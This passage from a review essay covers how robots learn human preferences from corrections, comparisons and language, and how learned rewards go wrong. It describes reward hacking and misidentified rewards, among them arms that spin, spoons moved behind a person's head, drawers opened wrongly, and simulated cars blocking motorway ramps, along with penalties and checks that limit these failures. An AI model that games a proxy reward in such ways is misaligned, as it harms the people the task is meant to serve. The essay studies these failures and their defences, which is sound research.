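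However, the user may only have wanted more room, and the same push also lowered the weight on speed by 0.2 because the bent path was longer and therefore slower. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. After six such pushes the weight on speed would be −0.2, and the robot would move slowly even with nobody nearby. People can hardly avoid such side effects when they push an arm with seven joints. Losey and colleagues therefore update only the feature that the person most likely meant to change. In the example this is clearance, and the weights become (1, 1.6). With this method, someone who wants the arm both slower and farther away has to correct it more than once.

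In two studies with a JACO arm, the robot began with the wrong reward and participants had to correct it mid-task. They taught it the task and preferred robots that learned from pushes to those that didn't. In simulation, the quick update did almost as well as a full solution that is too slow to run during a movement. The studies are good evidence that people can convey a goal by pushing, but weaker evidence about personal style, because participants were correcting the robot towards a known right answer.

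The update also treats every push separately. If a user lifts the arm over a vase and then presses it back down, the two pushes' effects on the weight for height roughly cancel, even though the pushes make sense together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore has the robot learn from a series of corrections at once.

### When people step in

The moment someone grabs the arm may also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who each supervised a robot arm for an hour while it put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. The researchers built flaws into the arm's planned movements, such as aiming at the wrong hole. Participants could intervene at any time, and made 3,585 corrections.

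Wang and colleagues tried to infer where a person wanted the block to go from where they first gripped the arm and which way they began to pull it. Adding the timing of the correction improved the estimate when the team left out corrections from the last tenth of the movement, but made it worse when they were included. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the hole. It may therefore help a robot react a little sooner, but in this task the robot could have learned as much by waiting for the person to let go.

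The study's other result matters more for choice models. A model with seven properties of the robot's movement, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the goal, predicted interventions better than the efficiency of its path alone. Earlier models had assumed that people become more likely to intervene as the path becomes less efficient. The same team had previously found that people intervened earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. A robot that takes every intervention as a sign of low reward would also learn from the needless ones. However, the team divided corrections rather than people between training and testing, so the model may predict less well for people outside the training data.

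### Corrections in words

A push can leave the robot unsure which feature the person cares about. If a user pushes a coffee cup away from a laptop, she may be protecting that laptop or anything electronic, or she may just want the cup nearer to her. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, in which a language model edits the robot's list of features after each spoken or typed correction. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model makes up to three edits:

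- It adds a feature for the distance to the laptop, if the list has none, and writes the code that computes it.
- It generalises that feature to cover other electronic devices.
- It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations then determine the weights. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. When the language model rewrote the whole list at once, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. Much of the benefit therefore comes from separating the three edits.

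Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than both a method that only added features and one that only removed them. However, the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and most people share preferences of this kind, such as keeping a candle away from tissues. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If a user worries about the wooden bowl because it belonged to her grandmother, FLEX might remove the one feature she cares about. FLEX also doesn't use words to set the weights, so "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't change how much distance counts.

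Robledo and colleagues' TacStyle is designed to handle requests for a little more or a little less. A neural network compresses each demonstration into a single number, and is trained to make the difference between two numbers proportional to the difference between the trajectories. Only the two extreme styles, such as the gentlest and the firmest wipe, need labels. A language model then picks a number for each request, with instructions to move by about 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more". If the tightest fold of a T-shirt is 1 and the loosest is 0, five requests for a slightly looser fold, at 15% each, bring the robot from 1 to 0.25.

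Robledo and colleagues trained TacStyle on 30 simulated demonstrations of wiping a table and 15 real ones of folding a T-shirt. It came closer to the intended styles than policies that took the words as direct input, unless those policies had labels for every style in the training data. When the same relative request was repeated several times, TacStyle kept adjusting the fold, while the alternatives soon got stuck. But all the requests were written by a second language model with extra knowledge of the task, so the results don't show how well TacStyle works with real users. The percentages also rely on "slightly" meaning the same to everyone, and a single number can't represent a request to wipe firmly but slowly.

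Some requests don't identify the task. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, consider a user who stands at the washing machine and says "help me with the laundry". Their system observes which tasks she does alone and which she asks the robot to do, and a vision-language model rates each task on 15 demands, such as bending or lifting. The system learns from these ratings which kinds of task she hands over. It then multiplies each possible task's relevance by her estimated preference for help with it. Suppose fetching the detergent has a relevance of 0.8 and picking up a sock 0.6. If she usually asks for help with bending, the preference scores might be 0.4 for the detergent and 0.9 for the sock. The products are 0.32 and 0.54, so the robot offers to pick up the sock.

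Aliasghari and Nejat tested three scenarios, in which the user had previously asked for help with reaching up, bending down or lifting. At least one of the robot's top two suggestions was suitable in 9 of the ten reaching trials and in all ten trials for both bending and lifting. Without the preference score, neither suggestion matched the user's habits in 7 of the reaching trials and 6 of the lifting trials, so the personal model makes a difference. But each scenario reused the same videos, so the ten trials mostly measure how consistent the language model is. The researchers themselves also judged the suggestions. Generating the candidates took about a minute on average. A faster setting reduced this to 20 to 24 seconds, but the number of successful trials fell to 8 for reaching and 7 for lifting, while bending stayed at 10.

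### Options the person never had

Each of these methods assumes something about how a person's feedback depends on their preferences. Human-model misspecification means that such an assumption is false, as when Robovie II's formula counted subject 3's stare as a sign of ease. The false assumption can be about what the person could have done, how they make errors, what they compare, or which features they care about. More feedback doesn't correct the mistake and may only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

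A robot can infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye and she doesn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

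The same thing can happen when the cautious user demonstrates a handover. Suppose she can't stretch her arm far, so she can show only trajectory A (0.9, 0.2) and an even closer one (1.0, 0.1). She shows A because it keeps the greater distance. A robot that modelled her options correctly would raise its belief that she is cautious from 50% to 55%. A robot that assumes she could have shown A, B or C will be 77% confident she is in a hurry, and will bring its arm close every time.

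Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from assuming the wrong option set in simulations where a robot had to cross a grid with patches of lava. They calculated regret, the true reward the robot lost because of the error. Median regret was 0 for every type of error, so the robot usually behaved as well as it would have with the right set. The robot did worst when its set included the best route but the person's didn't, and the person also had routes that were missing from the robot's set. Mean regret was then 2.06, slightly more than the 2 points for reaching the goal, and the largest loss was 24.7. When the robot's set contained all of the person's options and some extra ones, including the best route, mean regret was only 0.23.

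A few very bad cases account for the high mean. In one, the simulated person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded the opposite of the truth, that the person wanted long walks through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. In the handover example, adding the missing trajectory (1.0, 0.1) to the robot's set lowers its belief in "hurried" from 0.77 to 0.69, which helps but still leaves it with the wrong answer. Adding options doesn't help with the peanut shopper, because there the robot's mistake was to assume an option she didn't have. They also propose that the robot check its assumptions with the person, for example by asking whether she could have moved the arm farther away, but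 they hadn't tested this. PARAssist would benefit from such a check, since it treats every task a user did alone as one she preferred to do alone, when she may not have known that the robot could help.

### Errors that the model does not expect

Choice models allow for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that a small bias in a person's behaviour can, in the worst case, lead to an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward. They also identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

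The cup robot illustrates both results. Suppose the cautious user has a slight habit of picking whichever handover she saw first, which shifts her answers by two percentage points. If the robot keeps asking her to compare A with its near-copy (0.88, 0.22), the habit lowers her choices of the copy from 51% to 49%. The hurried user would also pick it 49% of the time, so with enough answers the robot becomes certain that the cautious user is in a hurry. Clearer questions, such as A against B, protect against small biases like this one. The habit lowers her choices of B from 77% to 75%, and the robot still correctly concludes that she is cautious.

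When a user corrects a robot by pushing it, her reaction time may bias the correction. If the arm approaches at 0.4 metres per second and she takes half a second to react, she pushes it when it is 20 centimetres closer than she wanted. A robot that doesn't account for this delay will set her limit 20 centimetres too close. The error is proportional to the delay, so an engineer who measures the delay can correct for it. Errors nobody has described are harder to correct, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that real interventions depend on several things that the usual models leave out.

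### What people compare

In the standard model for comparing clips, people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed instead that people judge a clip by how far the behaviour falls short of the best the robot could have done from the same starting point. They call this shortfall regret, which is different from what the robot loses by misjudging a person.

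Suppose a user wants her cup as soon as possible, so that each second of waiting has a reward of −1, and she watches two clips of two seconds each. In the first, the arm starts one second away from handing over the cup and moves away until it is three seconds away. In the second, it starts ten seconds away and moves straight towards her. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But the arm in the first clip has turned a one-second wait into a five-second one, a shortfall of 4, while the arm in the second has a shortfall of 0. With β = 1, the shortfall model predicts that she will pick the second clip 98% of the time.

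A robot that assumes preferences reflect summed rewards must explain such a strong preference some other way. Because the arm is farther from the user in the second clip, the robot may put a large weight on clearance and infer that she is cautious when she is actually in a hurry.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the shortfall model predicted real people's choices better than summed reward, and that the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that suited people better. They also proved that the standard summed-reward model can fail to identify the right reward even with unlimited answers. But the shortfall model takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out the best possible behaviour for every reward it considers.

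Researchers can also change how people answer instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried showing participants the quantities that the model assumes they use, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question. Each had a significant effect. Rewording the question is probably the easiest to use at home. Showing people the quantities works in an experiment where the researchers know the reward, but a robot that is still learning someone's preferences can't calculate those quantities correctly.

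### Preferences about things the robot does not measure

Suppose the cup robot, which measures only speed and clearance, plans a path over a laptop. The user pushes the arm off that path, which lowers speed by 0.1 and leaves clearance unchanged. With α = 2, the robot reduces its weight on speed from 1 to 0.8. It has wrongly learned that the user cares less about speed, and it will still carry coffee over the laptop.

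Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues addressed this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). As Wang and colleagues describe the method, the robot learns more from a correction when its current assumptions better explain what the person did. A hard push that barely changes any known feature is difficult to explain, because no preference about speed or clearance would make it worth the effort. If the robot's confidence in its explanation is 0.1, it lowers the weight on speed only to 0.98.

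This limits the damage but doesn't protect the laptop, since the robot still lacks the feature it needs. Low confidence is also ambiguous, because a clumsy push can be just as hard to explain as a push about something the robot doesn't measure. The method is weakest when the missing feature is correlated with a known one. The user who chose slow handovers because they were quiet gave answers that a preference for clearance also explained, so the robot had no reason to lower its confidence.

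Adding the missing feature is a better solution, and FLEX does this when the user can put the complaint into words. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, instead learned features from the options people explore while customising a robot. Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. They browsed thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, and each tried about 73 on the robot. A neural network then learned features that placed the signals a person had tried close together and those they had ignored farther away.

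Another 42 people ranked signals, and the team compared how well the robot could estimate their preferences using features from different methods. Features that used the browsing data did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. That count favours the team's method a little, because the team compared three versions of it with four alternatives, and the plain version came first only once. For head movements, even a network with random, untrained features predicted people's choices as well as the best of the trained networks.

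The learned features are also unnamed numbers, so a user can't look at the list and notice that something is missing, as she could with FLEX. The option-set problem also returns, because the method treats every signal a participant didn't try as one they had considered and rejected. Someone scrolling through a hundred signals may have missed a good one, as the shopper missed the cheaper peanuts.

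## Learned rewards that fit the answers and still mislead

A robot can learn the wrong reward from a person even if she answers every question correctly and the robot measures everything she cares about. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls this reward misidentification. The learned reward accurately predicts test answers that were kept out of the training data, but a policy that optimises it earns little true reward.

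One of their examples is a simulated robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. Almost every trajectory in the training data approaches the mouth from the front, and those that bring the spoon closer tend to be better. Two rewards fit this pattern. One is minus the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The other is minus the signed distance, which is negative when the spoon is behind the mouth.

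| Where the spoon ends up | Minus the distance | Minus the signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| 2 cm in front | −2 | −2 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm behind the mouth | −15 | +15 |

As long as the spoon stays in front, the two rewards give identical scores, so the Bradley–Terry model gives every answer the same probability under both. A robot that starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after 50,000 answers. Held-out answers can't distinguish the rewards either if they also concern approaches from the front. But if the robot optimises the signed version, the best place for the spoon is as far behind the person's head as the arm can reach.

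A single comparison could distinguish between the two rewards. If the user prefers a spoon 2 centimetres in front of her mouth to one 15 centimetres behind it, her answer makes the signed reward very unlikely. A robot that kept both rewards as candidates and chose its queries by information gain would pick a question like this one. A neural network trained once on a fixed set of answers produces only one estimate, with no indication that a different one would have fitted the answers equally well.

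### Three failures that look similar

A reward network overfits when it fits the answers it was trained on but predicts new ones poorly. Testing it on held-out answers reveals overfitting but not a misidentified reward, which predicts those answers well.

The learned reward may also be fine while the learning algorithm fails to find a good policy. To check this, one can use the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and a policy known to be good. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 124, so the algorithm had worked and the learned reward was at fault. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191 and the good policy scored 816, so the algorithm had failed.

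In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct but the policy still pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a designer trains the cup robot with a correct reward for reaching the user, who always sits in a red chair during training. The policy may learn to go to the red chair, and will then carry the cup there even when she is on the sofa. The correct reward would give this behaviour a low score. A misidentified reward, by contrast, gives the bad behaviour a high score, so training the policy for longer makes the behaviour worse.

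### Rewards that no answer can tell apart

The feeding robot would have benefited from more varied questions, but some ambiguity remains however many questions a robot asks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited answers. A reward is partially identifiable if the answers narrow it down to a set of candidates but cannot single out one of them. Four kinds of change to a reward can go undetected:

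- **Steps the robot can never take.** Suppose a headrest stops the arm from moving behind the user's head. The reward for being there can then have any value without affecting her answers or the robot's behaviour. But if she moves to a chair without a headrest, the same reward may send the spoon there.
- **Bonuses that cancel out.** Suppose the cup robot gains 3 points when the arm comes close to the user and loses them when it moves away or the handover ends. The total for a complete handover doesn't change, so comparing complete handovers can't reveal the bonus. This type of change is called potential shaping, and it never alters which policy is best. (Comparisons of short clips would reveal it, because a clip can end before the robot loses the points.)
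- **Scale.** Doubling every reward, like doubling the weights in the cup example, changes neither error-free answers nor the best policy.
- **The size of the gaps.** Error-free answers give the order of the options, but not always how much better one is than another.

The size of the gaps between rewards matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a user ranks a fast handover first, a slow one second and a spill last. The rewards (10, 8, 0) and (10, 2, 0) both fit this ranking. If the fast movement spills the drink 30% of the time, its expected reward is 7 in either case. The robot should therefore choose the slow handover under the first reward, where it is worth 8, and risk the fast one under the second, where the slow one is worth only 2.

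A person's mistakes can help distinguish the two rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a user with the first reward would pick the fast handover over the slow one 88% of the time, and a user with the second would pick it 99.97% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward of every step that can happen. However, this depends on people making errors exactly as the model assumes and on the robot knowing β.

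Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in one environment and computes the best policy. Moving to another environment is riskier because the robot may reach new places and because the same motor command may have different effects, for example if the cup is heavier. When the effects differ, a reward learned from demonstrations may give almost any value to the affected actions. This result assumes that the reward can depend on the state a step leads to.

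None of this explains the feeding robot, which could physically move behind the head, so unlimited comparisons of everything it could do would have separated the two rewards. The robot learned from a large but finite number of comparisons, and nearly all of them were about one side of the face.

### 52,326 comparisons of 324 trajectories

Tien and colleagues ran the first systematic study of the problem. They used three simulated tasks with a known true reward: moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get trajectories of varying quality, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced some fraction of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. A simulated user compared every pair among 324 trajectories, giving 52,326 answers, and always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. The team trained a reward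 network on these answers, trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out answers | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success when optimising the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success when optimising the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The feeding arm moved the spoon towards the back of the head and beyond, and the scratching arm turned its last section in circles near the itch. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored these policies higher than those that did the task properly.

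The high accuracy is less surprising given that the 1,770 test answers came from 60 new trajectories that the team had generated in the same way as the training data. These answers tested whether the reward could tell competent behaviour from partly random behaviour, and none involved an arm deliberately spinning at full speed. The number of training answers also overstates the variety of the data, because all 52,326 came from only 324 trajectories. Increasing the answers from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326 raised success in the feeding task from 6% to 44% and then to 60%, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching.

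### Distractors, noise and hidden food

The spinning arm shows how a distractor can mislead the robot. A distractor is a feature the robot measures that doesn't affect the person's preferences, such as how fast the arm's joints turn. In the training data, high joint speeds happened to coincide with slightly better trajectories, so the network gave them a small positive weight. This barely affected predictions, because speeds in the data varied little. But the policy could make the joints turn far faster than in any training example, and the small weight multiplied by a very high speed outweighed everything else in the reward.

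Success in the reaching task fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors the team left in. Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth matters and the network had only learned its effect incorrectly. In itch scratching, the measurements contained all the necessary information, but performance improved greatly only when the team added a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

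Noisy answers made misidentification worse without lowering test accuracy. A simulated user who followed the Bradley–Terry model gave the wrong answer for fewer than 3% of pairs. The reward learned from these answers predicted held-out answers at least as well as one learned from perfect answers, but it led to a far worse policy. In one comparison, a reward with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

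The third problem is hidden state, meaning that the person's preferences depend on something the robot can't observe. When the reward network had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With that information, it succeeded 97% of the time. (The success rate in the main experiment was only 60%, probably because the reward network was smaller.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. A robot therefore sometimes needs information to learn the reward that it doesn't need to do the task.

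All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the results can't be blamed on false assumptions about people. But the experiments don't show how often real users would run into the problem.

### What optimisation adds

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise it. This also happens with rewards that designers write by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a learned reward can be accurate on average while optimisation steers the policy to the cases the reward overrates most.

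Suppose a learned reward is exactly right for 999 handovers in 1,000 but overrates the other, a collision, by 5 points, enough to rank it first. The average error is only 0.005 points. If the robot picks the highest-scoring of ten random handovers, it will choose the collision 1% of the time. With the same reward, searching more handovers raises this to 23% for 256 and 95% for 3,000.

This is a simple case of a more general problem. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, as *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes. Regret is at most twice the largest error the reward makes on any trajectory. If the average error is ε and every possible trajectory makes up at least a share q of the data, no single error can exceed ε/q, so regret is at most 2ε/q. In the collision example, this bound is 2 × 0.005/0.001 = 10 points,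 which is too weak to be useful. If the data leave out a trajectory entirely, q is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the robot's current behaviour. A proxy reward is correlated if its scores correlate with the true reward over the states and actions of the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow as long as people drive normally. But when the team trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway, so that traffic already on it moved freely while everyone else waited.

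The team proved a lower limit on how much the true reward changes:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation between the two rewards is r, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. It compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, and it grows very quickly if the new policy often does something the base policy rarely did.

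Suppose r is 0.8. A policy that gains 0.5 on the proxy with a χ² of 0.25 is certain to gain at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25 in true reward. The proxy score alone would favour a second policy that moves farther and gains 1.0 on the proxy with a χ² of 4, but that policy may lose up to (1.2 − 1.0)/0.8 = 0.25 in true reward.

The proof assumes that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. If the base policy never moves the spoon behind the head, the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that does. Using the guarantee also requires knowing r, which nobody can calculate without some information about the true reward. The guarantee applies to the average over everything the robot does, so a policy can meet it and still cause a rare disaster if enough small improvements offset the harm.

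### Staying close to a trusted policy

The formula suggests reducing the proxy reward by a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this remedy in five simulated settings. In one, a program doses insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on the insulin's cost. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered this reward to −599.0, while optimising it with the χ² penalty raised the true reward to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

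The kind of penalty matters. A common alternative, a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty on the actions the policy takes in each state, gave −73.4 in the insulin task, no better than the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single action, but over many hours the patient's blood sugar reaches dangerous levels. A robot arm that drifts a few millimetres closer at each step would raise the same problem. These figures are for the best penalty strength the team tried, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't pick the strength that way.

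Tien and colleagues had also tried a penalty on the feeding and reaching problems. They trained a classifier to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar behaviour, and reduced the reward for anything that looked unfamiliar. Performance got even worse, apparently because the policy found behaviour that the classifier misclassified. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a classifier, but kept retraining it as the policy changed. That probably explains part of the difference in results, although the tasks were different as well.

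One can also stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a stopping rule that prevented the true reward from falling in every case tested, partly because it was so cautious. On average, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. *FDPP* (2025) adapts an existing robot policy to people's preferences and adds a KL penalty for a more modest purpose, to keep the robot able to do its original task. This makes sense for matters of style, when the robot can already hand over a cup and only has to do it differently.

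### A drawer that stays shut

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how optimisation affects simulated robots that plan with a learned reward. One task was to open a drawer. The robot started with a policy that was copied from demonstrations and opened the drawer every time. At each step, it made 256 random variations of this policy's plan, scored them with the learned reward, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. A setting called the temperature determined how strongly the average favoured the highest-scoring plans. Bakshi and Bose call low-temperature searches hard and high-temperature searches gentle.

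One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without seeing their true scores. When he could tell the clips apart, his choices matched the true reward 97.6% of the time, and the learned reward predicted 97% of held-out answers. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with a gentle search but never with a hard search, because the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

| Drawer task | Average true reward | Drawer opened |
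|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, 300 human answers | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| Hard search, 500 simulated answers | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Hard search, 500 simulated answers, half of them about the planner's own movements | 834 | 8 of 10 |
| Calibrated search, 500 simulated answers | 840 | 50 of 50 |

In the second row, searching hard with the right reward improved on the copied policy, so searching hard is not a mistake in itself.

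The human answers probably did so badly because the researcher could not tell the two movements apart in 55 pairs. The hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put every pair in its true order, but never when they used only the pairs he had decided, again in true order. The planner chooses among small variations of one plan, so it depends on correct rankings of very similar movements. An "about equal" button lets the person skip hard comparisons, but the data then lack these rankings.

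Accuracy on held-out answers was a poor indicator of whether a reward was safe to optimise. The reward learned from 500 simulated answers predicted 88% of held-out answers, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true rewards. On a hopping robot, the correlation was 0.66 even though the reward looked poor on its training data. It therefore makes sense to test a reward on the movements the robot is about to choose between.

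### More answers and better questions

The theory supports collecting wider data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that provably competes with any policy whose behaviour the data cover. But covering the best policy requires knowing roughly what it does, and in a new home perhaps nobody knows that yet.

Collecting more answers helps with some tasks but not others. When Bakshi and Bose increased the number of simulated answers from 500 to 2,000, the hard search earned a true reward of 948 in the drawer task, more than the copied policy. In a plate-sliding task, 2,000 answers still led to a reward of 319, compared with 1,111 for the copied policy.

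A person can also give more information with each answer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a stated reason to each comparison and finds that this significantly reduces the influence of distractors. If the user picks the slow handover "because it stays farther away", the robot can attribute the choice to distance rather than speed. A reason would help less with the spoon, since "because it is closer to my mouth" fits both distance and signed distance as long as every example is in front of the face.

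Repeatedly asking people about the robot's own optimised behaviour addresses the problem more directly, because a mistake such as holding the spoon behind the head then appears in the next query. The evidence that this works is mixed. In what they call a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues trained a policy, compared ten of its trajectories with each other and with the old ones, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward still predicted answers well, but the policy still performed badly. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, asking half of the 500 questions about the planner's own movements raised the true reward from 504 to 834. When they also trained five reward networks and lowered the learned reward where these disagreed, the true reward rose to 975, higher than the copied policy's.

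The results may differ because Tien and colleagues added new answers to a large set of old ones, so each round changed the reward only slightly. Another possible reason is that their policy could move much farther from the training data than a planner that varies a copied policy. The success counts of 11 in 20 and 8 in 10 are too close to show much on their own, and the improvement in true reward is better evidence.

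In Bakshi and Bose's calibrated search, a judge compares 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and the robot calculates how often the learned reward agrees with the judge. The robot searches harder the more they agree, and doesn't search if they agree no more than half the time. This was the safest method they tested, but it mostly avoided harm rather than improving on the copied policy. In the drawer and plate tasks, the robot kept 86–94% of the copied policy's true reward, so the user would have been slightly better off without any search. It did better than the copied policy in the hopping task.

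Most of the rankings also came from the true reward, which no real robot has. When the person who gave the original answers ranked the runs instead, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because his rankings contained the same errors as the reward learned from his answers. When the other researcher did the ranking, it opened the drawer in all 10. This is a problem for personalisation, because nobody else can judge what the cautious user likes.

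### Opening the wrong drawer on a real robot

Luo and colleagues found a failure that is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task. They told a robot to open the middle one of several drawers and trained it with Robometer, a general-purpose model that estimates from video whether a robot followed its instruction. In simulation, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. The team then tested the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each row of the table.

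| | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with a repaired reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer passes the usual test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time when both come from the robot's simulated attempts before training. But in most of those failures the robot achieves very little, which makes them easy to spot. When the failed attempt opens the wrong drawer, Robometer scores the success higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

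Robometer's scores explain why both outcomes become more common. Before training, its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 across all attempts. If a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, the best policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), where β here is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its type, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, because both replace other attempts, which scored about 0.18 on average. These rough estimates are fairly close to the actual results.

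When the penalty is strong, every type of attempt that scores above average becomes more common, but when it is weak, the highest-scoring types crowd out the rest, which can include successes. This crowding out occurred in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed random inputs to the original policy. With one of the two learning algorithms, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell in both training runs. A strong penalty does not solve the problem. In the main experiments, wrong-drawer failures increased at every stage as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler optimisation only delayed them.

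The true reward determines whether the main result counts as reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. The trained policy is better than the original if only opening the right drawer affects the score, but slightly worse (10.2 − 10.9 = −0.7 points per 100 attempts) if opening the wrong drawer loses as many points as opening the right one earns.

The repaired reward in the last row deals with the cause. After each simulated attempt, the computer puts back every object that the instruction doesn't mention, renders the images again and scores the new ones. An attempt that opens the wrong drawer then looks as if the robot has done nothing. This repair needs a simulator but no extra answers from people. It wouldn't help a person who objects to how the arm moved, because putting the objects back doesn't change the arm's path.

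Luo and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. The designer runs the original policy for a few hundred attempts, labels failures of a particular kind, and tests whether the reward scores them above the attempts they could replace. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of the team's simulated studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. This is strong evidence that the check works for failures that somebody has thought of and that the original policy already makes. If a feeding robot has never moved its spoon behind anyone's head, the designer has no examples of that failure to label.

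## Serving people who want different things

A company that sells thousands of robots has to decide how many rewards to train. In a pooled design, everyone's feedback trains one reward and every robot behaves the same way. In an individual design, each person's feedback trains a separate reward. In a group design, the company sorts users into a few groups and trains one reward for each.

Suppose 1,000 users answer 50 questions each. A reward function shared by all users can be trained on 50,000 answers, while one for a single user can be trained on only 50. If the users are split into five equal groups, each group's reward function can be trained on 10,000. The extra answers help only if the people who gave them want roughly the same thing.

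### The average of two distances

Suppose half the users want the robot to stand 0.5 metres away and half want 1.5 metres, and each person's discomfort is the square of the error in metres. At 1.0 metres, everyone has a discomfort of 0.25. At 0.5 metres, half the users have none and the other half have 1, so the average is 0.5. Average discomfort is lowest at 1.0 metres, a distance nobody wants. If people tolerate errors of up to 0.2 metres, 1.0 metres suits no one, whereas either 0.5 or 1.5 metres would suit half of them.

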